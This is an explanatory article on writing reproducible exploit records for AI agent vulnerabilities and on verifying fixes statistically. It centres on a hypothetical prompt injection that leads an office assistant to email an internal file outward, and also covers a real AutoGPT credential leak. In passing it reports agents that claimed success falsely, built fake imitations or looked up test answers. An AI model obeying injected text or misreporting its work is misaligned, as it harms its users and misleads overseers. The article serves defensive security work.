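# Reproducible exploit documentation and open exploit libraries for AI agent vulnerabilities

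## What is an AI agent vulnerability, and what is an exploit record?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read outside data and take actions with tools. People use agents to search files, answer email, review code and run commands on servers. An agent vulnerability is a weakness in the model, or in the software around it, that lets an outsider turn those abilities against the people the agent works for, for example by making it leak a file or run an unwanted command. An exploit record is a written account of one such attack, with enough detail for another person to repeat it, confirm the harm and test a fix. Security researchers have documented flaws in ordinary software for decades, but agent vulnerabilities are harder to document because nobody can tell from source code alone how a model will respond to a given piece of text.

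### The model and the harness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The AI developer Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. For security purposes, "harness" can cover all the software around the model that runs tool calls, holds permissions and determines what needs approval.

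The model only produces output, usually text. To open a file or send a message, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which the harness carries out or refuses. The security news site Help Net Security points out in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* that the harness becomes the security boundary when no person checks each step. A model's level of safety therefore depends on its harness. A model that leaks a file by email in one product cannot do so in another that has no email tool.

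A hypothetical AI office assistant reads documents in a folder that a company shares with its suppliers, and it can send email. An employee asks it to summarise the week's new documents.

1. The harness sends the model a block of text containing its standing instructions, a description of the tools and the employee's request.
2. The model writes a tool call for the new documents. The harness checks that the assistant may read the folder, fetches the documents and adds their contents to the block of text.
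3. The model processes the longer text. On a normal day it now writes a summary, the harness shows this to the employee, and the loop ends.
4. Today one document comes from an outsider, who has included a passage meant for the assistant. The model treats the passage as an instruction and writes a tool call for an email to an outside address, with a file from the company's side attached.
5. The harness checks that the assistant may send email. It may, and the message goes out.

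To show this safely, a tester replaces the real secrets with a canary, which is a harmless marker file. If the canary arrives in the outside mailbox, the attack worked.

In this example, nobody stole a password, and every tool call had the permission it needed. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the harness as a security checkpoint that limits the model to authorised tools and to data the user has permission to see. That check is useful, but here it determines only whether the assistant may send email on the employee's behalf, not whether the employee or the supplier's document prompted the email.

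### Flaws that work through the model, and flaws in the software

Step 4 is a prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) attributes this to models' inability to natively distinguish data from instructions. The employee's request and the outsider's passage reach the model in the same input, and nothing in that input reliably establishes which of them has authority. The damage depends on what the agent can do. Microsoft, summarising a list of ten agent risks from the software security foundation OWASP, notes that many of them appear when an agent can read untrusted content as instruction, chain tools and act with delegated identity, all of which the office assistant does in a single request.

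The harness can also have the same bugs as any other program. Three come up often in agent software:

- **Missing authentication:** a service accepts commands without checking who sent them.
- **Path traversal:** a file name from outside leads the program out of the folder it should stay in.
- **Command injection:** the program pastes outside text into an operating-system command, and the system runs part of that text as a command of its own.

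None of these depends on misleading the model. The attacker's input could have the same effect if a fixed script replaced the model. A programmer can usually find and correct the faulty lines of code, but nobody can do the same for a model's tendency to follow stray instructions.

NIST makes much the same distinction. It puts authentication and memory flaws among the risks that agents share with other software, and asks instead about risks that come from the embedded model. These include prompt injection, poisoned training data, planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective. The last risk needs no attacker, so it can cause a serious incident even when there is no exploit to record.

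The distinction is more useful for sorting flaws than for sorting attacks, since one attack can use both kinds of flaw. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in version 0.4.2 of AutoGPT, an open-source agent. One AutoGPT function copied a code repository from a web address that the model supplied. Before connecting, the function inserted the user's GitHub username and access key into the address, and the check on the address accepted any host that used an encrypted connection. Outside content that steered the model to an attacker's server would therefore make the harness send the user's credentials to that server. The attack needs both the influence over the model, which determines the destination, and the software flaw, which sends the credentials there.

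Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found leaks and trust failures in three vendors' coding agents, told Help Net Security that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism" and that the actual vulnerabilities lay in how the harness made trust decisions. On his reading, the office assistant's flaw is that the harness lets an outside document lead to an email to an outside address with no further check. This is persuasive because a rule in the harness applies whatever wording the attacker chooses, whereas a model trained to resist one passage may follow the next. But an assistant whose job includes writing to suppliers must still be able to send such emails, so how readily the model follows stray text also matters. A record that describes only the harness or only the model therefore omits something a repair might change.

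### Where the attack enters

Liang and colleagues use "attack path" to mean a feasible chain from a value the attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as changing a file, making a privileged call to another service or running a command. A direct path begins at an interface the attacker can reach, such as a chat window or programming interface. An indirect path begins in an external source that the agent reads later, such as a retrieved document or a tool's response. The entry point is separate from the mechanism, so the office assistant could suffer four different attacks.

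| | Works through the model | Works through a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct path** | A guest with access to the chat window persuades the assistant to email a file the guest may not see | A stranger sends commands to a control interface that has no login |
| **Indirect path** | A passage in a shared document leads the assistant to email a file | The harness pastes a document's title into a system command, and part of the title runs |

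Showing that a path connects an agent's inputs to its dangerous tools is harder than listing them. For the shared document, the assistant has to open the file, the passage has to change the tool call, and the call has to meet the email tool's conditions. The attack fails if the harness truncates long documents and cuts off the passage, if the tool accepts only addresses inside the company, or if the employee has to approve each message and declines this one. An exploit record therefore has to state these preconditions. Otherwise, a reader with a slightly different set-up may see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the report was false.

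### From a finding to a public notice

The usual vocabulary comes from ordinary software security, and most of it carries over to agents. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a **vulnerability** as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Implicit policies matter for agents. The company with the office assistant may never have written down that its files stay inside unless an employee decides otherwise, but that is still its policy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contain the same wording and add a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a passage in a document merely makes the assistant write its summary in verse, the injection has succeeded, but without a security impact there is normally no vulnerability under those rules.

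The CERT Coordination Center also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, meaning one particular deployment. If the vendor ships the office assistant with outside email switched on and no safeguards, the product itself may be vulnerable. If one customer's administrator removed a safeguard, the flaw may exist only in that customer's installation.

An **exploit** uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. The CERT guide defines it as software, which fits agents imperfectly because the exploit against the office assistant is a paragraph of prose. A **proof of concept** is the smallest demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw. For the office assistant, it would consist of one document, one canary file and a mailbox the tester controls.

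The **exploit record** documents that demonstration so that other people can use it. Liang and colleagues built a system that produces the core of such a record for each suspected attack path: the type of path, the entry point, the sensitive operation, the supporting places in the code and the required preconditions. For the office assistant, the path is indirect, the entry point is the shared folder and the sensitive operation is sending email. The preconditions are that the assistant can read both the outsider's document and the canary, and that it can send email to outside addresses without approval.

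At that stage the record is still a hypothesis. Liang and colleagues accept a path as exploitable only after an attempt on a running system passes a verifier, which checks independently of the attacker and the agent that the harmful outcome occurred. The agent's own account is not acceptable as evidence. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the office assistant, the verifier checks the mailbox, because the assistant might report that it sent the file when the mail server rejected it, or present a summary that omits the email it just sent.

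After confirming a flaw, the finder has to decide whom to tell. **Coordinated disclosure** means reporting the flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Under an **embargo**, those who know of the flaw agree to keep it private while the vendor prepares a fix or other protection. In the CERT Coordination Center's ideal sequence, the vendor confirms the report and gives a timetable, the finder may test the patch before release, and the two exchange drafts of their public notices. On the agreed day, each publishes an **advisory**, which names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy.

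The advisory usually carries an identifier from **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public system that gives disclosed vulnerabilities shared names. The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them vendors, to assign identifiers and publish the matching records. It does not require any particular disclosure policy, so an identifier does not prove that anyone kept an embargo. The term "CVE" causes some confusion because people use it for the identifier, the record, the whole list and the programme that runs it.

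A CVE record often includes two further labels. **CWE** (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a list of weakness types, such as path traversal, and the CWE entry in a CVE record gives the kind of mistake that caused that particular product's flaw. **CVSS** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, recommends that suppliers include both the CWE entry and the string of ratings behind the CVSS score.

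### Three things called an exploit library

People use "exploit library" for collections that do quite different jobs, and someone who consults the wrong one can come away with false comfort.

A catalogue of techniques describes methods of attack without tying them to a product. For example, SAFE-MCP, which OpenSSF hosts, lists over 80 techniques against models that use tools. It takes its approach from MITRE ATT&CK, an established catalogue of attackers' methods in conventional computing. Each technique has its own identifier, so two security teams can be sure they mean the same thing. The office assistant's flaw would fall under a general entry about instructions hidden in retrieved content. A designer could use that entry to check a planned product for the same weakness, but it would not show customers whether version 2.3 of the assistant is safe to run.

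That customer needs a register of real cases. The CVE List is the largest common reference of this kind, with one record for each vulnerability. A record there would name the assistant, the affected versions and possibly the root cause. It doesn't have to include a working demonstration, so an engineer who has just written a patch may find nothing in the record to test it with.

The most useful collection for the engineer is a set of runnable tests. Each test packages a vulnerable version of the software with the conditions of the attack and a verifier. Liang and colleagues built one such collection, AgentXploit-Bench, from 72 publicly reported vulnerabilities in agent software. The office assistant's test would start the affected version with its model and settings fixed, place the document in the folder, make the employee's request and check the outside mailbox for the canary. The engineer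 can run the test before and after the patch to compare the results. This kind of collection also comes closest to giving an attacker a working exploit.

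## What must a report contain for someone else to reproduce the exploit?

Many exploits are hard to reproduce from their reports because the finder left out details that seemed obvious at the time. Researchers have measured how such omissions hinder reproduction in ordinary software, and their results are a good guide to what a report of an attack on an AI agent must contain.

### What missing details cost

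*Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018) examined 368 publicly reported memory errors in Linux software, which are flaws that let an attacker manipulate a program's memory to crash it or gain unauthorised access. Five experienced analysts tried to reproduce each one from the information its reporters had published.

The analysts followed a fixed procedure so that the results would depend on the reports rather than their hacking skill. If a report did not name the operating system, they used a Linux release from about the year of the report. If it included an exploit file without instructions, they used a standard method for that type of file. If they could not find the vulnerable version number or a proof of concept, they counted the case as a failure because guessing either would have taken too long.

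The analysts reproduced between 4.5% and 43.8% of the flaws covered by each of five popular security websites. When they combined all the linked pages and filled the remaining gaps with their default settings, they reproduced 202 of the 368 flaws, or 54.9%. They then spent another 2,000 hours on the 166 failures, about 12 hours each, and brought the total to 95.9%. So nearly all the flaws were real, and the analysts had spent most of their time rediscovering details that the original reporters probably knew.

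Reporters most often left out installation options, which the analysts could usually guess. Reporters much less often left out how to trigger the flaw, but that omission caused more failed reproductions.

| Detail | Cases where the detail was missing | Cases where the analysts' default did not work |
|---|---|---|
| How to trigger the flaw | 97 | 74 |
| Installation options | 350 | 43 |
| Proof of concept | 43 | 38 |
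| Software configuration | 323 | 6 |
| Operating system | 84 | 4 |
| Software version | 1 | 1 |
| How to confirm the flaw | 132 | 0 |

Some reports looked complete but were wrong. The team found and fixed errors in 33 exploit files. Another report listed version 8.6 of coreutils, a package of basic Linux commands, as vulnerable, but the flaw existed only in a patch from the SUSE distribution. The exploit would have done nothing on Ubuntu with the same version installed.

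A vendor that cannot reproduce a flaw may drop the report. Mu and colleagues describe a Facebook user who found a way to post on anyone's timeline. Facebook's engineers ignored the report because it lacked detail, until someone hacked the chief executive's timeline.

AI agents can now do some of this detective work cheaply. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-Genie, a group of language-model agents that starts from a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software, and writes an exploit and a verifier. Given 841 CVEs from June 2024 to May 2025, it reproduced 428 at an average cost of $2.77 each. About half of the 428 had no public proof of concept.

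Missing information still caused many of the failures. CVE-Genie ran out of money or time in 198 cases, often while building the software or searching for a working exploit. Most of these cases involved web applications with too little information about the flaw or the installation. CVE-Genie could not build any of the vulnerable versions of the forum software Discourse, because the installation file only linked to outside documentation that the agents could not open.

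Ullah and colleagues also tested CVE-Genie with less information, using 15 CVEs it had reproduced consistently from full records. It reproduced 11 without the advisories and proofs of concept, 10 without the code of the fix, and nine from the short CVE description alone. These were easy cases by design, so the losses could be greater on harder ones.

A proof of concept also helped more with some types of flaw than others. For authentication bypasses, which let an attacker get past a login, CVE-Genie succeeded in all four cases with a proof of concept but in only four of the 11 without one. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser, it succeeded about 46% of the time either way. The authentication sample is small, but the difference makes sense because authentication bypasses, like many attacks on agents, often depend on several steps in the right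 order.

*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that login details had a particularly large effect on whether agents could reproduce an exploit. The study paired three agents with three models and tested each pairing on 12 SQL-injection flaws, in which outside text changes a database query. On average, the pairings triggered 50% of the flaws with a ready-made login token, 28% when the agents had to log in by themselves, and under 3% with no login information. The paper's summary puts the drop from incomplete login information at over 33.3%, but the individual results imply a relative drop of 44% between the ready-made token and the agents' own logins. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with only 12 flaws, but all nine pairings did worse each time they had less information.

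None of these studies tested attacks on AI agents, and the two newer ones used models that are no longer current. A stronger model could probably fill more gaps in a poor report. But an engineer investigating an agent also has more to guess, because the outcome depends on the model's input, its memory and the actions the harness allowed.

### What to record about an agent

The attack on the office assistant depends on how the harness and the model handle the supplier's text at each step. The studies of ordinary software do not cover these steps, so the following fields come from working through them.

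The report should give the full model identifier from the logs, the date of the test and any settings that affect the output, such as reasoning effort or temperature. The model determines whether text the agent reads leads to a tool call, and a vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Without these details, an engineer who sees the attack fail a month later won't know whether someone fixed the flaw or the vendor switched models.

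Older software is easier to preserve. Mu and colleagues packaged their vulnerable programs so that other researchers could run them, and CVE-Genie saves a copy of the whole virtual machine. But an outside finder cannot copy a model that runs only on the vendor's servers. If the vendor retires the model, the original logs may be the best remaining evidence.

The report must also give the version of the harness and of any plug-ins or connectors that supply it with data. A small update could change how much of a document reaches the model or which email addresses the assistant may use. If the report gives only the model version, two people could test the same model and get different results, for the same reason that coreutils 8.6 was vulnerable on SUSE and safe on Ubuntu.

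The system instructions, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, can also change the result. Suppose one customer has told the assistant to act on requests in supplier documents so that it can process orders automatically. The vendor may fail to reproduce the attack with its default instructions and reject the report, even though other customers might have given the assistant the same instruction. If the finder cannot see the instructions, "vendor default, text unknown" is still a useful entry because the vendor can look them up.

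For tools and permissions, the record should list what the agent can read, what actions it can take and whose account it uses. Liu and colleagues' login results are the closest parallel from ordinary software. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *AXE*, which describes a system of language-model agents that tests whether suspected web flaws are exploitable. AXE exploited 12 of 40 known flaws. In 11 of the 25 failures analysed, it had not met the conditions for the attack. Five of those 11 involved a login or user role that it had ignored, and three involved a configuration setting.

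Excess permissions can be just as misleading. If the tester gives the office assistant an administrator's account, the assistant may send files that an ordinary employee's assistant couldn't open. The attack would then look much worse than it is for most customers.

Approval mode is whether the harness asks a person before it acts. If the finder turned approvals off and forgot to record this, the vendor might test with them on, see a confirmation window and close the report. If a window appears, the record should include what it displayed, because an employee who sees the outside address and the name of the attached file has a fair chance of stopping the attack, while one who sees only "Send email?" has little information to judge by.

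Some agents keep notes between conversations, so the report must also include the state of the agent's memory. If an earlier test left a note that the supplier is trustworthy, the attack could work for the finder but fail for everyone else. The simplest solution is to start each attempt with an empty memory. If the attack depends on an earlier conversation, the finder should include that conversation in the steps.

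A report must state where the untrusted input appeared, including which document contained the passage, where it was in that document, what else the agent read, and in what order. This position is the agent's equivalent of the trigger method, the detail that the analysts' defaults got wrong most often in 2018. A passage that works on page 2 may fail on page 40 because it never reaches the model. The vendor also needs the exact text, though the finder may withhold it from the public.

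Preconditions are whatever must be true before the attack starts. It helps to list what the attacker needs separately from what the victim does. To attack the office assistant, the attacker needs permission to upload a file to the shared folder, and the employee has to ask for a summary of the new documents. If the report leaves out the upload permission, readers may think that anyone on the internet can carry out the attack. If it leaves out the employee's request, an engineer may upload the document, wait and see nothing happen.

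The report should give the number of attempts and successes, because an agent may behave differently when someone repeats the same test. If the attack worked in two of 20 attempts, an engineer who tries it once and sees it fail has learned very little about whether the exploit works.

The report should describe the observed effect as a change outside the conversation, such as an email that arrived or a file that disappeared. "The assistant followed the instruction" is too vague, since it could mean anything from an odd sentence in a summary to a stolen contract.

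Logs show how the steps led to that effect. For the office assistant, they would include the text the model received, its tool calls, the harness's decisions and the mail server's delivery record, all with timestamps. Without logs, an engineer whose attempt fails cannot find where it diverged from the original. Logs can also contain passwords and private documents, which is another reason to run the test with artificial data.

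Finally, the record should list everything the test created and explain how to remove it. A document left in the shared folder could later affect a real employee's assistant, and a note left in memory could spoil the next attempt. CVE-Genie had a similar problem when one of its agents changed a system setting and the run failed. A new run in a clean environment succeeded.

A complete report is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Mu and colleagues argue that reporting systems could save a lot of work by making a few fields compulsory. For agents, the best candidates are the fields that an engineer cannot safely guess: the versions of the model and harness, the permissions and approval mode, the exact untrusted input and its position, and the evidence of harm. A vendor can often fill in other details, such as its default system instructions. Software could collect much of the record automatically,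 since the harness already has the version numbers, settings and tool calls.

### Why an agent's claim of success is not proof

Confirming a reproduction was the easiest part of the 2018 study. The analysts counted a reproduction as successful if the program crashed, and this default worked in every case. An AI office assistant that emails a file to the wrong person doesn't crash, and its own account of what it did may omit the email.

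An agent used to reproduce a flaw can itself be unreliable. While developing CVE-Genie, Ullah and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to install the vulnerable software and continued with a simplified imitation they had built. Sometimes they installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, or assumed that a server was running without checking. The researchers added separate agents to criticise the work. When they removed these critics in a test on 15 CVEs, successful reproductions fell from 15 to eight and false ones rose by 47%.

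Exploit code may run without errors and still not trigger the flaw. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, which covered 80 web flaws, the agents' exploit code ran in 25% to 70% of cases, depending on the pairing of agent and model, but triggered the flaw in only 8.8% to 21.3%. Counting every completed run as a success would have greatly overstated the results.

The verifier therefore has to check the target. AXE uses an external evaluator that looks for effects such as a changed database, a new file on the server or access to private data. Sajadi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the evaluator finds the effect, regardless of what the agents claim.

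CVE-Genie gives a clear example of proof by state change, in which the tester knows the target's state before the attack and checks for a specific difference afterwards. The flaw in this case let people delete data without permission. The verifier adds a record with a known identifier to the database, runs an exploit that asks the application to delete that record without logging in, and then checks whether the record is gone.

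A weak verifier can still pass exploits that don't work. CVE-Genie's first verifier for a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that processes database queries, searched the exploit's output for the name of an error, so a script that only printed the name would have passed. After another agent criticized this verifier, CVE-Genie wrote a new one, which confirmed that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error came from the library's own code.

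The same problem could arise with the office assistant. Searching its reply for "email sent" would show only what the assistant claimed. A tool call in the harness log would be better evidence, but it would show only that the assistant tried to send the file. Checking the outside mailbox would show whether the file arrived, but the tester should use a different canary for each attempt so that a delayed email from one isn't counted as a success in the next.

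A control test is also worthwhile. The tester repeats the request with the same document but without the attacker's passage. If the assistant still emails the file, the passage did not cause the leak, and the finder has probably discovered a different problem.

Sajadi and colleagues treat a failed attempt by AXE as a reason for a person to review the report, not as evidence that the software is safe. CVE-Genie's critics were better at catching bad work than at recognising good work, so they rejected some valid reproductions. This bias is reasonable for someone who wants a trustworthy collection of exploits, but it would be dangerous for a vendor who took every rejection to mean that the report was a false alarm.

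A report can be wrong even when the exploit succeeded. AXE wrote instructions for each of its 12 successful exploits, and the researchers followed them in fresh environments. Eleven sets of instructions worked and included a clear way to confirm success. The twelfth failed because its steps differed from the commands AXE had successfully run. A finder can catch this kind of mistake by asking a colleague to follow the draft on a clean test system without further help.

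### How to prove impact without causing harm

Canaries work well in a test system the finder controls. On a live service, the most convincing evidence of a leak would be someone's private data, but collecting it would cause the harm the finder is trying to prevent.

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron faced this problem at OpenAI. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that they first took control of OpenAI's help forum through a flaw in an image-processing library. They then used a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets people log in to multiple services with one account, to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Those accounts gave them access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and through it to the company's internal code.

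Although neither flaw was a prompt injection, the case is relevant to agents because the employees had connected Codex to other services, which made control of their accounts much more valuable.

To prove their access, the researchers used an employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed change for others to review) in OpenAI's main internal code repository. They say they chose this method to avoid learning any sensitive information. They added the evidence to their submitted report, contacted people at OpenAI and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, about 14 hours after the first submission, and later asked them to remove the link to the pull request from their public account.

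The pull request was good evidence for the same reason as the deleted database record. OpenAI could find it in its own system and see which account had opened it, without trusting a screenshot or Codex's description of what it had done. The researchers also didn't need to copy any code.

The pull request by rootxharsh and colleagues proved that they could propose a change from inside the company, but not that they could get it into a product or read the employees' email. They describe access to other connected services as a possibility. A report should likewise separate what the finder demonstrated from what seems likely to follow, which the vendor can investigate with less risk.

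A finder may also lack permission even when the evidence is harmless. OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward but said that its programme explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the reward covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side. The researchers had also acted through a real employee's account. If a vendor offers test accounts, a finder can usually show the same weakness with two of them, one as the attacker and the other as the victim, without involving real employees.

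### A complete record for the office assistant

The following record is for the hypothetical office assistant. The finder used a made-up company with no real documents, and sends the full version of the record to the vendor. The public version leaves out the attacker's passage but includes its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. Someone who already has the passage can use the fingerprint to check that it matches.

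| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A passage in a supplier's document makes the assistant email an internal file to an outside address |
| Model | Build of 12 June 2026, according to the harness log; default settings; test date 3 August 2026 |
| Harness | Office assistant 2.3 with document connector 1.8 |
| System instructions | Vendor default, text unknown; no additions by the customer |
| Tools and permissions | Ordinary employee's account; can read the supplier folder and one internal folder; can send email to any address |
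| Approval mode | No approval for reading files or sending email, which is the default |
| Memory | Empty at the start of every attempt |
| Untrusted input | Three-page document from a supplier's account; passage in the main text of page 2; third of five new documents |
| Attacker's passage | In the vendor's copy only; fingerprint in both copies |
| Attacker's preconditions | A supplier account that can upload to the shared folder; knowledge of the internal file's name |
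| Victim's action | The employee asks for a summary of the week's new documents |
| Attempts | 20 attempts, 14 successes; attack success rate 70% |
| Control test | 20 attempts without the passage; no emails sent |
| Observed effect | The canary for that attempt arrived in an outside mailbox that the finder controls |
| Logs | Model input, tool calls, harness decisions and mail-server records for all 40 runs |
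| Clean-up | Delete the supplier's document, the canary and the test emails; clear the memory; close the supplier account |
| Not tested | Other versions, other models, email attachments, and set-ups that require approval |

The reproduction steps use these conditions:

1. Restore the artificial company from its saved copy and check that the assistant's memory is empty.
2. Put a file with a new canary in the internal folder.
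3. Upload the five documents in the recorded order, using the supplier's account for the third.
4. Log in as the employee and ask for a summary of the week's new documents.
5. Watch the outside mailbox for ten minutes. Count the attempt as a success only if the new canary arrives.
6. Save the logs, then carry out the clean-up.

An engineer at the vendor can now repeat the attack without guessing. If it fails, the engineer can use the logs to look for the reason. For example, the vendor's test system might run version 2.4 of the harness, or someone might have turned on approval for outside email.

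The six failed attempts are useful too. Suppose the logs show that in five of them the model described the passage in its summary but did not act on it. In the sixth, the model wrote the tool call and the harness approved the call, but the mail server was temporarily down. The verifier correctly counted 14 leaks, but the assistant had followed the passage 15 times. The vendor needs both numbers, because the sixth attempt would also have caused a leak if the mail server had been working.

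## How can a fix be verified when an agent does not behave the same way twice?

The finder's attack on the office assistant failed in six of 20 attempts before anyone had tried to fix it. If the vendor's engineer installs a patch, replays the attack once and sees no leak, the patch may have worked, or the attack may have failed as it sometimes did before the patch. The engineer needs to identify what makes the results vary, hold as many of those factors constant as possible, and repeat the attack often enough to measure the remaining variation.

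### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, but on most servers the output can still vary between runs.

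Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. The researchers sent an open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the researchers made the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

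One different token can change every later step an agent takes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent set-ups ten times each on 500 programming tasks, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Temperature 0 did not remove the spread. In one pair of attempts at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a single phrase. One attempt then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task.

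Stored memory also adds variation. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports that the number of correct answers varied by 13 when a test of 1,540 questions was repeated six times at temperature 0. The paper attributes this partly to borderline cases in what the system wrote to memory. Web content can also change between runs, and an agent may find something the tester did not plan for. NIST found that GPT-5 had looked up a published solution to a hacking exercise and submitted the answer. An agent could likewise find the advisory for the flaw an engineer is testing.

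Finally, the provider may switch a hosted model between runs.

| Source of variation | What the tester can pin | What the tester can only record |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature, and the starting number for random choices if the software accepts one | The output of each run |
| Numerical differences | Hardware and serving software, for a model on the tester's own machines | The time of each run, for a hosted model |
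| Model updates | A downloaded copy of an open model | The identifier in the logs of a hosted model |
| Web content | Saved copies of the pages | Whatever the agent retrieved from a live site |
| Stored memory | The starting state, restored before each run | What the agent wrote during the run |

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program that runs models on the user's own hardware. Customers of a hosted model can't turn on such a mode. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests saving a model's responses and reusing them. Reusing responses makes a run repeatable, but it only tests how the harness handles them. It can't show how a retrained model would respond to the same document.

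Pinning everything can also make the tested agent behave differently from the deployed one. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. An exploit's success rate could shift just as much, so the engineer should use the settings that customers use. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a sensible compromise in which simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, while the model runs at temperature 1.0, the default for most providers. Any differences between runs then come from the model.

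### The test, step by step

The vendor has replaced the model build that the finder used, so the engineer starts with a new measurement.

1. **Reproduce the attack on the vulnerable version.** The engineer restores the recorded conditions and runs harness 2.3 until the verifier finds the canary in the outside mailbox. If this never happens, a pass after the patch would mean nothing.
2. **Measure the attack success rate.** The engineer makes 40 attempts, each with an empty memory and a new canary. Twelve leak the file, a rate of 30%.
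3. **Change only the fix.** The next release may contain dozens of other changes, so the engineer applies the patch alone to a copy of version 2.3.
4. **Repeat under the same conditions.** In 40 attempts on the patched copy, no canary arrives.
5. **Check that ordinary tasks still work.** The assistant must still summarise documents and write to suppliers.
6. **Keep the case as a regression test.** The vendor runs it again after every change to the model or harness, in case the old fault returns.

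The finder measured 70% on the older build, so comparing the patched version with that figure would attribute to the patch any improvements already in the new build.

The same problem can occur within the engineer's own test. If all the "before" runs happen on Monday and all the "after" runs on Friday, an unannounced model update on Wednesday could explain the whole improvement. Mixing the runs of the two versions in random order exposes both to the same changes.

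### What zero leaks in 40 attempts can prove

The patch almost certainly had an effect. If it had none, the chance that all 12 leaks would fall among the unpatched runs would be less than one in 10,000. But the vendor also needs to know how often the attack might still work, and 40 attempts are too few to estimate that well.

If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 7.2% for 40 attempts. If a flaw still worked 7.2% of the time, about one in 20 tests of 40 attempts each would show no leaks, and a flaw with a higher rate would pass less often. The bound is not an estimate of the leak rate, which may well be zero.

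| Attempts with no leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Chance that a flaw with a 5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 60% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 13% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Less than 0.001% |

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. If one leak appears in 300 attempts, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

A flaw that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten replays. An attacker can also try more than once. With a residual rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 7.2%, the highest rate that the engineer's 40 attempts did not rule out, it is over 99.9%. A supplier who can upload a new document every day would reach 100 attempts in a few months.

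### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public test in which neither assumption held. Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded.

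The formula would put the upper bound at about 0.05%, but the assistant processed the emails in batches, and when the first few in a batch were obvious attacks, it became more suspicious of the rest. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise. Irarrázaval had to change the set-up to give each email a fresh context. A real attack that arrived alone among ordinary messages might have had a better chance. The senders also varied in skill, and Willison (2026), a software developer, objected that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

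Irarrázaval paid more than $500 in model fees, or about eight cents per email, so 300 attempts would cost roughly $25. Longer tasks cost more, but a vendor could afford far more than ten replays for many agents.

If the harness saves and reuses the model's first response, or the model runs in a fully deterministic mode, 300 identical attempts amount to one observation. The engineer would then have to vary something realistic, such as the other documents in the folder, and could draw conclusions only about the variations tested.

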